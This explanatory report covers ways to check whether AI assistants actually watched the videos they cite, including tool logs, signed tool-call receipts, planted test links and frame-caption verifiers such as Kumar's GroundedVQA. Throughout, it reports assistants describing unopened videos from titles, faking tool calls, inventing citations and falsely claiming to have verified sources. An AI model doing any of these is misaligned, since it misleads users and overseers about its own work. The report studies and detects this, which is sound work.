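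A quotation is much harder to guess than a timecode. To check a quotation, a program can download the video's captions, or make a transcript with speech recognition, and look for the closest match to the quoted words. It should ignore punctuation and capitalization and allow for a few misheard words. It should search the whole transcript before comparing timecodes, because a real quotation may carry a timecode that is minutes off. If the video has no captions, a system that relies on captions could not have obtained the quotation from the video, but one that processes audio could have.

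A quotation that matches a video's transcript is stronger evidence of access if the words are hard to find elsewhere. Suppose a system with the transcript would quote a certain sentence correctly 90 percent of the time, and one without it would do so 1 percent of the time. If access and no access were equally likely beforehand, a match raises the probability of access to 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.01), or about 99 percent. If the sentence also appears in the video's description or in a news article, a system without the transcript might get it right 60 percent of the time. A match then raises the probability only to 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.60), or 60 percent. Matching a short, common phrase such as "let's get started" is almost no evidence of access.

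In the knife video, the closest match to the quotation is at 3:05, where the presenter says, "I go for about fifteen degrees." The quotation is therefore false, but this does not show that the assistant never opened the video, because an assistant that had the transcript could also have misquoted it.

### What the tool log can settle

Software that runs an assistant can log every search the assistant makes and every page or file it requests. The log shows access only if it contains a successful request for the cited video, made before the assistant wrote the claim, along with what the request returned. A success status alone is not enough, since Gemini's link tool reported "success" for YouTube links when it had probably fetched only the text of the page. For the knife citation, the log contains a search but no attempt to open the video, so if the log is complete, the assistant never opened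 it.

Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, used such logs to find how often research systems opened the links they cited. The ranges cover four sets of research questions:

| System | Cited links opened |
|---|---|
| QUEST | 29–74% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16–30% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 9–19% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.1–3.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.2–2.3% |
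| DR Tulu | 0–0.5% |
| Gemini Deep Research | Not disclosed |

The systems could still have known something about pages they did not open. Luna worked mostly from excerpts in its search results, typically about 585 characters long. Anthropic's search tool returns page content to Claude in encrypted form, so the researchers could not tell how much of each page Claude received without opening it. For a video, a short search excerpt might well come from the description and contain nothing said in the recording.

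Logs also need careful reading. OpenAI's log lists some page openings as separate actions and includes others in the results of other calls, so counting only the separate actions would have missed about three-quarters of the openings. QUEST has a second model read each page and passes only an extract to the model that writes the report. Gemini Deep Research discloses no browsing steps, so this check can't be used on it.

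A model can open a source and still report it inaccurately. When Singha Roy and colleagues gave Luna and Sonnet 5 the full text of the documents they had cited, the share of claims that materially overstated the evidence fell only from 29 to 23 percent for Luna and from 61 to 51 percent for Sonnet 5. Adding instructions to match each conclusion to its evidence lowered the share to 12 percent for Luna and 25 percent for Sonnet 5.

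Developers can build a log check into the assistant. The system in *Wayfinder* (2026) keeps a citation in its memory only if a tool returned the document's identifier. This filters out citations of invented documents, but it would accept the knife citation, because the search had returned the video's address. A stricter rule would require that a tool had returned a transcript, audio or frames from the cited video.

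The log of tool calls has to come from the software, because a model can write a convincing tool call that never happened, as older Claude models did. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes a system in which the software signs a receipt for each call with a secret key that the model never receives. A second program then checks the model's answer against the receipts in less than 15 milliseconds. It caught 94.2 percent of references to tool calls that never happened. However, Basu had inserted these errors into otherwise correct answers, and errors that models make on their own may be harder to catch.

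When Basu's system cannot record an outside agent's tool calls, it fetches the cited addresses itself, which caught 78.4 percent of invented addresses. If an address is real, fetching it shows what the page contains now, but not whether the agent opened it.

### Planted tests

A tester without access to the log can send the assistant links for which the right response is already known. Willison's invented news addresses were an early version of this method, and OpenAI's broken-tool test applies it to failed searches. For video, a useful set would include these four cases:

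| What the tester sends | Honest response | Sign of invention |
|---|---|---|
| An address with no video behind it | Reports that it found no video | Describes a video |
| The address of a private video | Reports that it could not open it | Describes its contents |
| A real address with a false title in the question | Points out the mismatch | Describes what the false title suggests |
| A public video whose contents contradict its title | Describes the actual contents | Describes what the title suggests |

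The last case is the most informative, because the link works and the title and channel match. The tester could upload a video called "Sharpening for Beginners" that shows someone patching a bicycle tyre. The presenter could say "copper giraffe", and a card reading "velvet anchor" could appear on screen without anyone mentioning it. Nobody could guess either phrase, so an assistant that reports only the spoken one must have received the sound or a transcript, and one that reports only the written one must have received frames. The tester would need new phrases for each round, in case the old ones had appeared in search results or training data.

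If the assistant from the knife example describes a sharpening lesson when given this link, that shows it sometimes answers from a title alone. The assistant is then more likely to have done the same for the original citation, but this isn't proof, because it may open some videos and not others.

If an assistant passes 60 planted tests without a mistake, its true failure rate on such links could still be almost 5 percent, since an assistant that fails 5 percent of the time has about a 5 percent chance of passing all 60. The tester should also include ordinary videos to catch needless refusals. Basu's benchmark for the receipt system likewise mixes 600 correct answers with 1,200 that contain planted errors. Of those errors, 200 are citations of sources that the agent never fetched.

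### Why asking the model is weak evidence

Asking a model whether it watched a video is not a reliable test, because it can write "yes" either way. If the record of its tool calls is no longer in its input, it has nothing to check its answer against. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes a study by the phone maker Oppo in which a research system's output listed 24 references and included the claim that it had verified every source, although several of the links were dead.

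If a model is asked whether it opened a source, a "no" is not much more reliable than a "yes", because the question suggests that something is wrong and the model may apologise for a mistake it did not make. If the model has the log of opened sources in its input, its reply may be accurate, but the log is better evidence.

Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, questioned models more carefully. They had each model list 1,000 titles of books and articles on computer science, many of them for works that did not exist. For each title, they asked the model directly whether the work existed, repeating the question ten times and recording the share of "yes" answers. They also tested this indirectly by asking who wrote the work in three separate conversations, then having the model estimate how much the lists of names overlapped.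 The names should be the same each time if the model has learned about the work, but will often differ if it is guessing.

Both methods worked fairly well for GPT-4. Given a real title and an invented one, the indirect questions scored the real title higher about 88 percent of the time, and the best direct question did so about 89 percent. Combining the methods worked better than using either alone. However, GPT-4's answers could be consistent and still wrong. For example, it invented the title *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making* and named the same two authors all three times it was asked, because they had written a real book called *Introduction to Operations Research*.

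This work is now mainly of historical interest. Agrawal and colleagues tested only older models (GPT-3, ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Llama 2) and no videos, so their results don't show whether the method works on today's assistants or on video citations. The method was also designed to detect whether a model had learned about a work in training, not whether it had opened the work. An assistant with a search tool could correctly name the channel behind the knife video every time without opening the video. Questions about the presenter's clothes or the last thing on screen would be a better test, though a model might give the same likely guess each time.

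### What an access record would show

Users would not need to question the model if the assistant displayed a short record beside each citation. For the knife video, it could look like this:

| Item | Record |
|---|---|
| Source | "Sharpening for Beginners", Steel and Stone, 12:40, with the full address |
| How the assistant found it | Web search, 14:02:11 |
| Attempts to open it | None |
| Received | Title, channel, date, description |
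| Not received | Transcript, sound, frames |
| Part of the video covered | None |

If the assistant had opened the video, the record would also need to include the interval between frames, the part of the transcript or audio it received, and any errors or truncation. A user could then see, for example, that the assistant had cited a quotation at 47:10 after receiving only the first 20 minutes of the video.

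Basu's receipts already contain several of these items, including the tool's name, the time, the number of results and a few extracted facts. They also contain a hash of the output, a short code calculated from the data. Someone who has kept a copy of the output can use the hash to confirm that nobody has changed it, but the hash does not reveal the output. A developer would also have to save the transcript or frames for anyone to inspect them later.

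The record should also show when a tool returned the wrong kind of content. *Outcome Monitors* (2026) describes software for catching tools that fail silently. When it detects a problem, it adds a note to the tool's output giving the expected and observed results. For a video link, the note might be "expected a transcript, received a page title". The model receives this note, and the assistant could also show it to the user.

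A record that lists only the cited sources would be incomplete. Amani and colleagues found that 14 to 53 percent of claims in answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Grok were supported only by pages that the assistant had found but not cited. A claim attributed to a video may therefore have come from an article in the same search, and a user could discover this only if the record included the article.

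Basu's system gives users labels ranging from "Fully Verified" to "Ungrounded", but for a claim based on an outside source, it checks only that the agent fetched the source. Users could easily take "verified" to mean that the source supports the claim. A label such as "Transcript received, 0:00 to 12:40" would be harder to misread.

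## How can a claim with a timecode be checked against the video?

Checking whether an assistant reported a video correctly requires comparing each claim with what the video shows at the cited time. A record of what the assistant received is not enough. Software can make the comparison using only the video and the finished answer, so the method also works on assistants whose logs are not public.

Suppose an assistant writes, "At 2:10 the cook adds a spoonful of salt and says the pasta needs nine minutes." An automatic check has four steps:

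1. Split the answer into single claims, each with its timecode. This sentence contains two, one about the salt and one about the cooking time.
2. Fetch the evidence at 2:10 and just before and after it. The claim about the salt needs frames, and the claim about the cooking time needs the speech.
3. Describe the evidence, using a program that never receives the claim.
4. Test whether the description, if accurate, makes the claim true.

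The first step, splitting the answer into separate claims, matters because part of a sentence can be right and another part wrong. In *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning*, Wan, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared ways of splitting answers with how people split them. Replacing words like "it" with what they refer to, then splitting one sentence at a time, gave the closest match. They also set aside sentences that only draw a conclusion, such as "therefore the statement is wrong", because no moment in a video can show a conclusion.

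### Kumar's pipeline

Kumar built a small system called GroundedVQA that checks claims against video frames. Its drafting model returns an answer as a list of claims with timecodes, so the program doesn't have to split the answer into claims afterwards. For each claim, the program extracts the frame at the cited time from the original video. A small vision model, Qwen2-VL-2B, then writes a *blind caption*, a description of the frame written without seeing the claim. Finally, the system compares the caption with the claim.

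If the caption supports the claim, the program labels the claim "grounded" and stops. Otherwise it repeats the process with the frames five seconds later and five seconds earlier, and if neither supports the claim, it labels the claim "unverified". The user sees the label and a frame. For an unverified claim, this is the last frame the program tried, so a user checking the verdict also needs to see the frame at the cited time.

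Checking the neighbouring frames as well allows for slightly wrong timecodes, but it gives a false claim three chances to pass. If the last step wrongly accepted 5 percent of captions at random, a false claim would pass about 14 percent of the time.

Kumar tested the system on *Big Buck Bunny*, an animated film of just under ten minutes. Five questions had answers in the film. Another five had false premises, such as asking for the colour of a car when the film has no car, and two asked what happens at the very beginning or end. The system drafted 40 claims in reply, and Kumar ran them through three designs for the verifier, the second with two different prompts:

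| Verifier | What it compares with the claim | Claims flagged, out of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Vision model, asked directly | The frame | 0 |
| Language model, strict prompt | A blind caption | 40 |
| Language model, lenient prompt | A blind caption | 0 |
| Entailment classifier | A blind caption | 12 |

### Why asking the vision model failed

In the first design, the vision model was given the frame and the claim and asked whether the image supported the claim. It answered yes every time, even to the claim that the car in the video was blue. Its reasons just restated the claims. After inspecting the frames, Kumar concluded that the model was agreeing with a leading question rather than using the image.

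Other research has found the same tendency. In *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes*, Chan, Suresh and colleagues (2026) tested LLaVA-1.5, an older open model, on paired questions for which the correct answer was yes about half the time. The model said yes more than 90 percent of the time on three of the six benchmarks. *VaPR* (2025) reports a similar tendency in the Qwen2-VL family, which includes Kumar's vision model. A bias of this size could explain Kumar's result, since a model that accepted 90 percent of false claims would accept 11 in a row about 31 percent of the time.

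Chan and colleagues traced part of the bias to attention, the weights that set how much each part of the input affects the model's next word. LLaVA's later layers put a lot of weight on the text before the image, which contained little useful information. When the researchers moved that weight to the image and the question, the model output "yes" less often and usually became more accurate. Moving the weight to the question alone helped more than moving it to the image alone, so too little attention to the image doesn't fully explain the bias.

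Larger models do better when asked directly, but they still miss most errors. Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *VidOmni-Bench*, had five models write long captions for 500 videos, lasting from 4 seconds to 90 minutes, and had people mark the wrong sentences. They then asked various models which sentences were wrong. These are some of the results, averaged over the captions:

| Model | Wrong sentences it found | Flags that were right |
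|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, with sound | 39.9% | 54.7% |
| GPT-5 mini | 33.2% | 39.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 19.6% | 35.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 4.2% | 5.5% |

This task was harder than Kumar's because the models had no timecodes showing where to look, and newer models may do better. But the smallest model in the table, which is about the size of Kumar's, found almost nothing. Gemini 3 Flash's combined score also fell by nearly half on captions it had written, which suggests that assistants may be worse at checking their own answers.

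### Why the language model flagged everything or nothing

In the second design, the vision model wrote a blind caption, and the language model that had drafted the claims judged whether the caption supported each one. The judge received only text, so it could no longer agree with a claim by ignoring the picture. But when told to answer strictly, it rejected all 40 claims. It rejected one because the caption had "squirrel character" instead of "squirrel", and another because the caption did not repeat the claim's timecode. When Kumar changed the prompt to tolerate paraphrases, the judge accepted all 40.

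The judge had to decide how far a claim could differ from the caption's wording and still count as supported. Kumar argues that chat models are not calibrated for such decisions, so small changes in the prompt can move them from one extreme to the other. It was reasonable for some verdicts to change, since the two prompts asked for different standards, but neither standard should have produced the same verdict on every claim.

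Stronger judges are much more stable. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) asked 25 judge models whether statements were true, using pairs of prompts with the same meaning. Changing the wording reduced agreement by about 5.7 percentage points more than repeating the same prompt. The loss was 18 points when the judges rated summaries from one to five, so a yes-or-no question is safer for checking claims. However, these judges relied on their own knowledge, so the result may not apply exactly when a judge compares a claim with a caption.

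### What the entailment classifier did differently

One text *entails* another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Researchers train small classifiers to label pairs of texts as entailment, contradiction or neutral, where neutral means that the first text neither entails nor contradicts the second. In Kumar's third design, such a classifier took the blind caption as the first text and the claim as the second, and the claim passed only if the label was entailment.

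| Type of question | Claims | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer is in the film | 19 | 19 | 0 | 0 |
| False premise | 14 | 3 | 7 | 4 |
| Beginning or end | 7 | 6 | 1 | 0 |

The classifier flagged 11 of the 14 claims on false-premise questions and none of the 19 on ordinary factual ones. It labeled seven of those 11 neutral. A caption of a forest, for example, doesn't rule out a blue car, so it doesn't contradict a claim about one. If Kumar had flagged only contradictions, the verifier would have caught four claims.

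The comparison with the language model was not quite fair, because Kumar also removed timecodes from the claims given to the classifier, and at least one of the language model's rejections was due to a timecode.

A test on text shows the effect of ignoring the neutral label. Lakshmi Narayanan, Narenkarthik and Naren Kumar (2026), in *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs*, checked 2,035 scientific and clinical claims against five sentences from a source. A similar classifier scored 0.32 out of 1, while the general model Qwen3-8B scored 0.79. The classifier received one sentence at a time, and the rule for combining its results compared only entailment and contradiction. As a result, it gave a definite verdict on 978 of the 1,025 claims that the evidence did not settle. In most of those cases, the classifier had given neutral a probability above 90 percent.

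On the data where every claim had a definite answer, the classifier was right 74 percent of the time and the general models 70 to 78 percent, so a bad combining rule partly explains the low overall score. But Qwen3-8B's score also weakens Kumar's view that the type of model matters more than its size. Kumar's failed judge had 3 billion parameters, and a larger one might have handled the captions well. The judge models in the Gemini audit, for example, usually agreed with people.

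Using both kinds of model doesn't always help. When Lakshmi Narayanan and colleagues accepted a definite verdict only if the classifier and the general model agreed, Qwen3-8B's score fell to 0.74, because the classifier overruled many correct verdicts. The two models agreed on only 31 percent of claims, and were right about 91 percent of those.

### How much 40 claims can show

With so few claims, the true rates could be very different from those measured. The 95 percent confidence interval for 11 out of 14 runs from about 52 to 92 percent. Although there were no false alarms among 19 claims, the true rate could still be as high as about 17 percent. The real uncertainty is larger because the 14 claims came from only five questions, and claims from the same answer tend to succeed or fail together.

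The 79 percent catch rate counts as misses the three claims that passed the verifier, but Kumar checked them and found that they were true. When asked about a human character, for example, the drafting model had replied that "the character" was peeking out from behind a rock, which was true of the frame but did not answer the question. Kumar does not report checking the other 11 claims by hand. If they were all false, the verifier caught every false claim, but some may have been true statements that it wrongly flagged.

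The result for factual questions is weaker evidence than it looks. The drafting model wrote its claims from Qwen2-VL-2B's captions, and the verifier then had Qwen2-VL-2B caption the same frames again. The second caption was likely to resemble the first, so the claims would match it even where both captions were wrong. For example, if Qwen2-VL-2B mistook a rabbit for a squirrel both times, the verifier would accept a false claim about a squirrel.

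Claims from another assistant would probably cause more false alarms. For example, the assistant might correctly report that a mug is red when the blind caption mentions only a person at a table. The classifier would label the claim neutral, and the program would flag it. More detailed captions would help, but no caption can describe everything in a frame.

The paper's figures also conflict. One table lists an overall flag rate of 0.68 for the classifier, but the breakdown by question type shows 12 out of 40, or 30 percent. The breakdown is more credible because it matches the separate count of labels. The same table lists a flag rate of 0.12 for the language model, but the text reports only 0 and 100 percent.

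Finally, the check can pass a true claim about the wrong moment. Kumar's system selects captions by meaning, so the captions for a question about the beginning can come from anywhere in the film. If the drafting model accurately describes a frame from the middle, the claim passes, as six of the seven claims about the beginning or end did. A program could catch many of these errors by checking whether the timecode falls in the part of the video the user asked about.

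### Why most flags can be wrong

Half of Kumar's questions with a clear right or wrong premise were traps, but most claims in ordinary answers are supported. This makes false alarms much more important. If *b* is the share of claims that are unsupported, *s* the share of those that the checker flags, and *f* the share of supported claims that it flags by mistake, then the share of flags that are right is

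*bs* / (*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

Suppose 50 of 1,000 claims are unsupported. A checker that catches 79 percent of them flags about 40. If it also flags 10 percent of the 950 supported claims, that adds 95 false alarms, so about 29 percent of its flags are right. If it flags 2 percent of the supported claims instead, that adds 19 false alarms, and about 68 percent of its flags are right.

| False-alarm rate | Flags that are right if 5% of claims are unsupported | Flags that are right if 19% are unsupported |
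|---|---|---|
| 2% | 68% | 90% |
| 10% | 29% | 65% |
| 17% | 20% | 52% |

The two shares of unsupported claims are close to the shares that the most lenient and the strictest judges found in the Gemini audit. Kumar's test doesn't show which row applies, because its result of 0 false alarms out of 19 is compatible with all three false-alarm rates.

Such a checker can be useful even if most of its flags are wrong. In the example with 95 false alarms, about 865 claims pass and about 10 of them are unsupported, which lowers the share of unsupported claims from 5 percent to 1.2 percent. A person would have to review 135 flagged claims instead of all 1,000. But an assistant that deleted every flagged claim would remove more than two supported claims for each unsupported one.

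A second automatic check of the flagged claims would reduce false alarms. If it had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, about 77 percent of the claims flagged twice would be unsupported, but the two checks together would catch only about 62 percent of all unsupported claims. Two checkers that use the same blind caption will not make independent mistakes, because both will miss whatever the caption leaves out.

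### Speech and on-screen text

Kumar's pipeline does not use sound, so it cannot check the cook's nine minutes. To check a claim about speech, a program would take the part of the transcript around the timecode and test whether it entails the claim. This needs no blind caption because the transcript is already text, but a speech recognition program must produce the transcript without access to the claim. For direct quotations, the program would also have to compare the exact words.

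The extract must include enough context. If the cook says, "A lot of people will tell you nine minutes. That's far too long," an extract that ends after the first sentence could seem to support the claim. A classifier trained on pairs of sentences is harder to use with longer extracts, so a capable judge model may work better. The transcript must also identify the speaker if the claim names one.

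If the extract does not support the claim, the program should search the rest of the video, in case only the timecode is wrong. *A Good Talk Does not Look Like a Summary, It Teaches You!* (2026), which evaluates video talks made from research papers, uses a method that would suit this search. A model receives one claim and the full timeline, checks each segment's narration and visuals, and records where the claim appears. If an assistant cites 2:10 for a claim that appears at 7:30 instead, the timecode is wrong, but a claim that appears nowhere in the video is probably wrong or comes from another source.

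Text on screen has to be checked separately, because a caption such as "a slide with a bar chart" cannot support a claim about the number on one of the bars. Text-recognition software can read the text from a full-size frame, but shrinking the frames to save computation can make this impossible. In *Seeing Through the MiRAGE* (Martin, Walden and colleagues, 2025), for example, the checkers received one frame every two seconds, reduced to the equivalent of 256 by 256 pixels. Small print on a slide is likely to be illegible at that size.

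When an event has both sound and picture, checking each separately is more useful than giving one verdict. *EVA-Cap* (2026), a project on describing videos with sound, instructs a judge model to check the audio and visual parts of each timed event separately, with spoken words in the audio part and on-screen text in the visual part. For a claim that a presenter says "fifteen degrees" while a slide shows twenty, separate verdicts would show which part is wrong.

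A citation can also specify the kind of evidence used. Wan and colleagues required models to cite a time range and either the picture or the sound, as in "audio, 0:42–0:46". Some of the models they tested could not process sound, yet up to 31.6 percent of their citations were to audio. A program can catch these false citations without examining the video, by comparing each citation with what the model received. Checking only whether the video supports the claim could miss them, because a model can sometimes guess from the picture what people are saying.

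### Claims that need several moments

Kumar's program looks at up to three frames, but it tests each caption separately. A true claim that someone picked up a cup and then put it down would probably fail, because no single caption would mention both actions. A program could instead put the captions in order, with their times, and test the claim against the whole sequence.

Errors of this kind are hard to detect even for models that receive the whole video. In the study by Kim and colleagues, larger models in the same family were better at finding wrong objects and locations, but their advantage was smaller for errors about actions, order and causes. Giving the models more frames did not clearly help.

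Other claims can be confirmed only by checking the entire video. One mention of the price disproves "she never mentions the price", but confirming that claim means checking everything she says. Confirming "he drops the ball three times" means finding every drop and counting each one only once.

Wan and colleagues let a model cite several video segments for one fact, then scored the citations on recall and precision. *Recall* measures how often the cited segments together entail the fact. For example, two segments, each showing one reading, could together entail the claim that a thermometer rose from 20 to 35 degrees. *Precision* measures how many of the cited segments are relevant, so adding a segment that shows only the presenter's face would lower it. The researchers combined the two scores and multiplied the result by *coverage*, the share of checkable sentences that have any citation.

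Among the models' standard answers, Gemini 3 Flash's had the best final scores, with 69 out of 100 on questions about everyday videos and 57 on academic ones. Even the best models failed to support roughly 30 to 35 percent of their claims. Gemini 3 Pro answered the academic questions as accurately as Flash but scored only 42, because it cited evidence for only 63 percent of the sentences that needed it, compared with 88 percent for Flash. The citations Pro did give were slightly better than Flash's, although Wan and colleagues take the gap between its accuracy and its score as a sign that stronger models often answer from memory and invent citations.

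The automatic checker also makes mistakes. The best model scored 73 out of 100 against people's judgments of whether a segment supported a fact. The errors partly cancelled out over whole answers, where the automatic scores had a correlation of 0.86 with people's scores. The method is therefore better suited to comparing assistants than to deciding whether a particular claim is supported.

Searching for evidence also seems to work better than asking a model to write a timecode. When Wan and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash write a small program that searched the video for each fact, it scored 76 on everyday videos, compared with 74 when the program predicted the times directly. But such programs lowered answer accuracy by about 7 points on average.

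### Citations to several videos

A report based on many videos can attribute a true claim to the wrong one, for example by citing a clip of the press conference for something shown in the flood footage. Martin, Walden and colleagues developed MiRAGE, a set of measures for scoring such reports. Despite its name, it does not concern descriptions of missing images. It divides a report into individual claims and gives each one the citations of the sentence it came from.

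*Citation precision* is the average support that the claims receive from the videos they cite:

CiteP = (1/*n*) Σ *s*(*c*, *D*)

Here *n* is the number of claims, *D* is the set of videos that claim *c* cites, and *s* is a support score from 0 to 1. If the cited videos support three of a report's four claims, its precision is 0.75. *Citation recall* uses a list of facts that people found in the videos. It is the fraction of those facts that the report states with a citation to a video that contains them. If the report does this for three of ten facts, its recall is 0.3.

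Making such a list takes a lot of work. In the WikiVideo dataset, people tied each claim to evidence in the picture, sound or on-screen text. According to Bhosale and colleagues, it covers 57 events and 427 videos, with about 51 such claims per event.

MiRAGE scores citations to whole videos and ignores timecodes, so a report gets full credit for citing the right video even if the timecode is wrong. Its simpler version also checks one video at a time and therefore cannot confirm a claim that needs two, such as that a bridge was standing in the morning clip and gone in the evening one.

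The main weakness is again the model that does the checking. Martin, Walden and colleagues tested several on claims about sound, picture or both:

| Checker | Sound | Picture | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLUE (3 billion parameters) | 89.8% | 74.6% | 70.1% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | – | 79.6% | – |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 81.9% | 50.5% | 45.2% |

About half of the video claims were unsupported, so guessing would give about 50 percent in the last two columns. People also judged which reports the videos supported. Rankings by automatic citation precision agreed only weakly with the human rankings, scoring 27 on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relationship.

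When the researchers asked people to rate the overall quality of the same reports, the ratings had little relationship to how well the videos supported the claims. A well-written report can get a high rating even if its citations are poor, so people's general impressions can't replace checking the claims against the video.

In the MAGMaR contest, which used these measures, Martin and colleagues found that the systems people liked best often declined to answer when the videos lacked the information. MiRAGE counted those refusals as missing or unsupported information. The system with the highest human rating, 3.8 out of 5, had a citation precision of only 0.27, while the one with the highest precision, 0.64, was rated 3.1 by people. *TRACE*, which describes a system that did well on both, concludes that MiRAGE is a reliable proxy for human judgment, but the full results do not support that.

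The highest precision score may also be inflated, because the system that earned it, a version of *MARQUIS* (2026), filtered its claims with CLUE, which the contest also used for scoring. The filter would tend to keep any claim CLUE accepted, including those it accepted by mistake. The claim-based versions of *MARQUIS* also do not use the videos' sound. They can achieve high precision by making only claims about what is visible, but their recall suffers because they miss facts mentioned only in speech.
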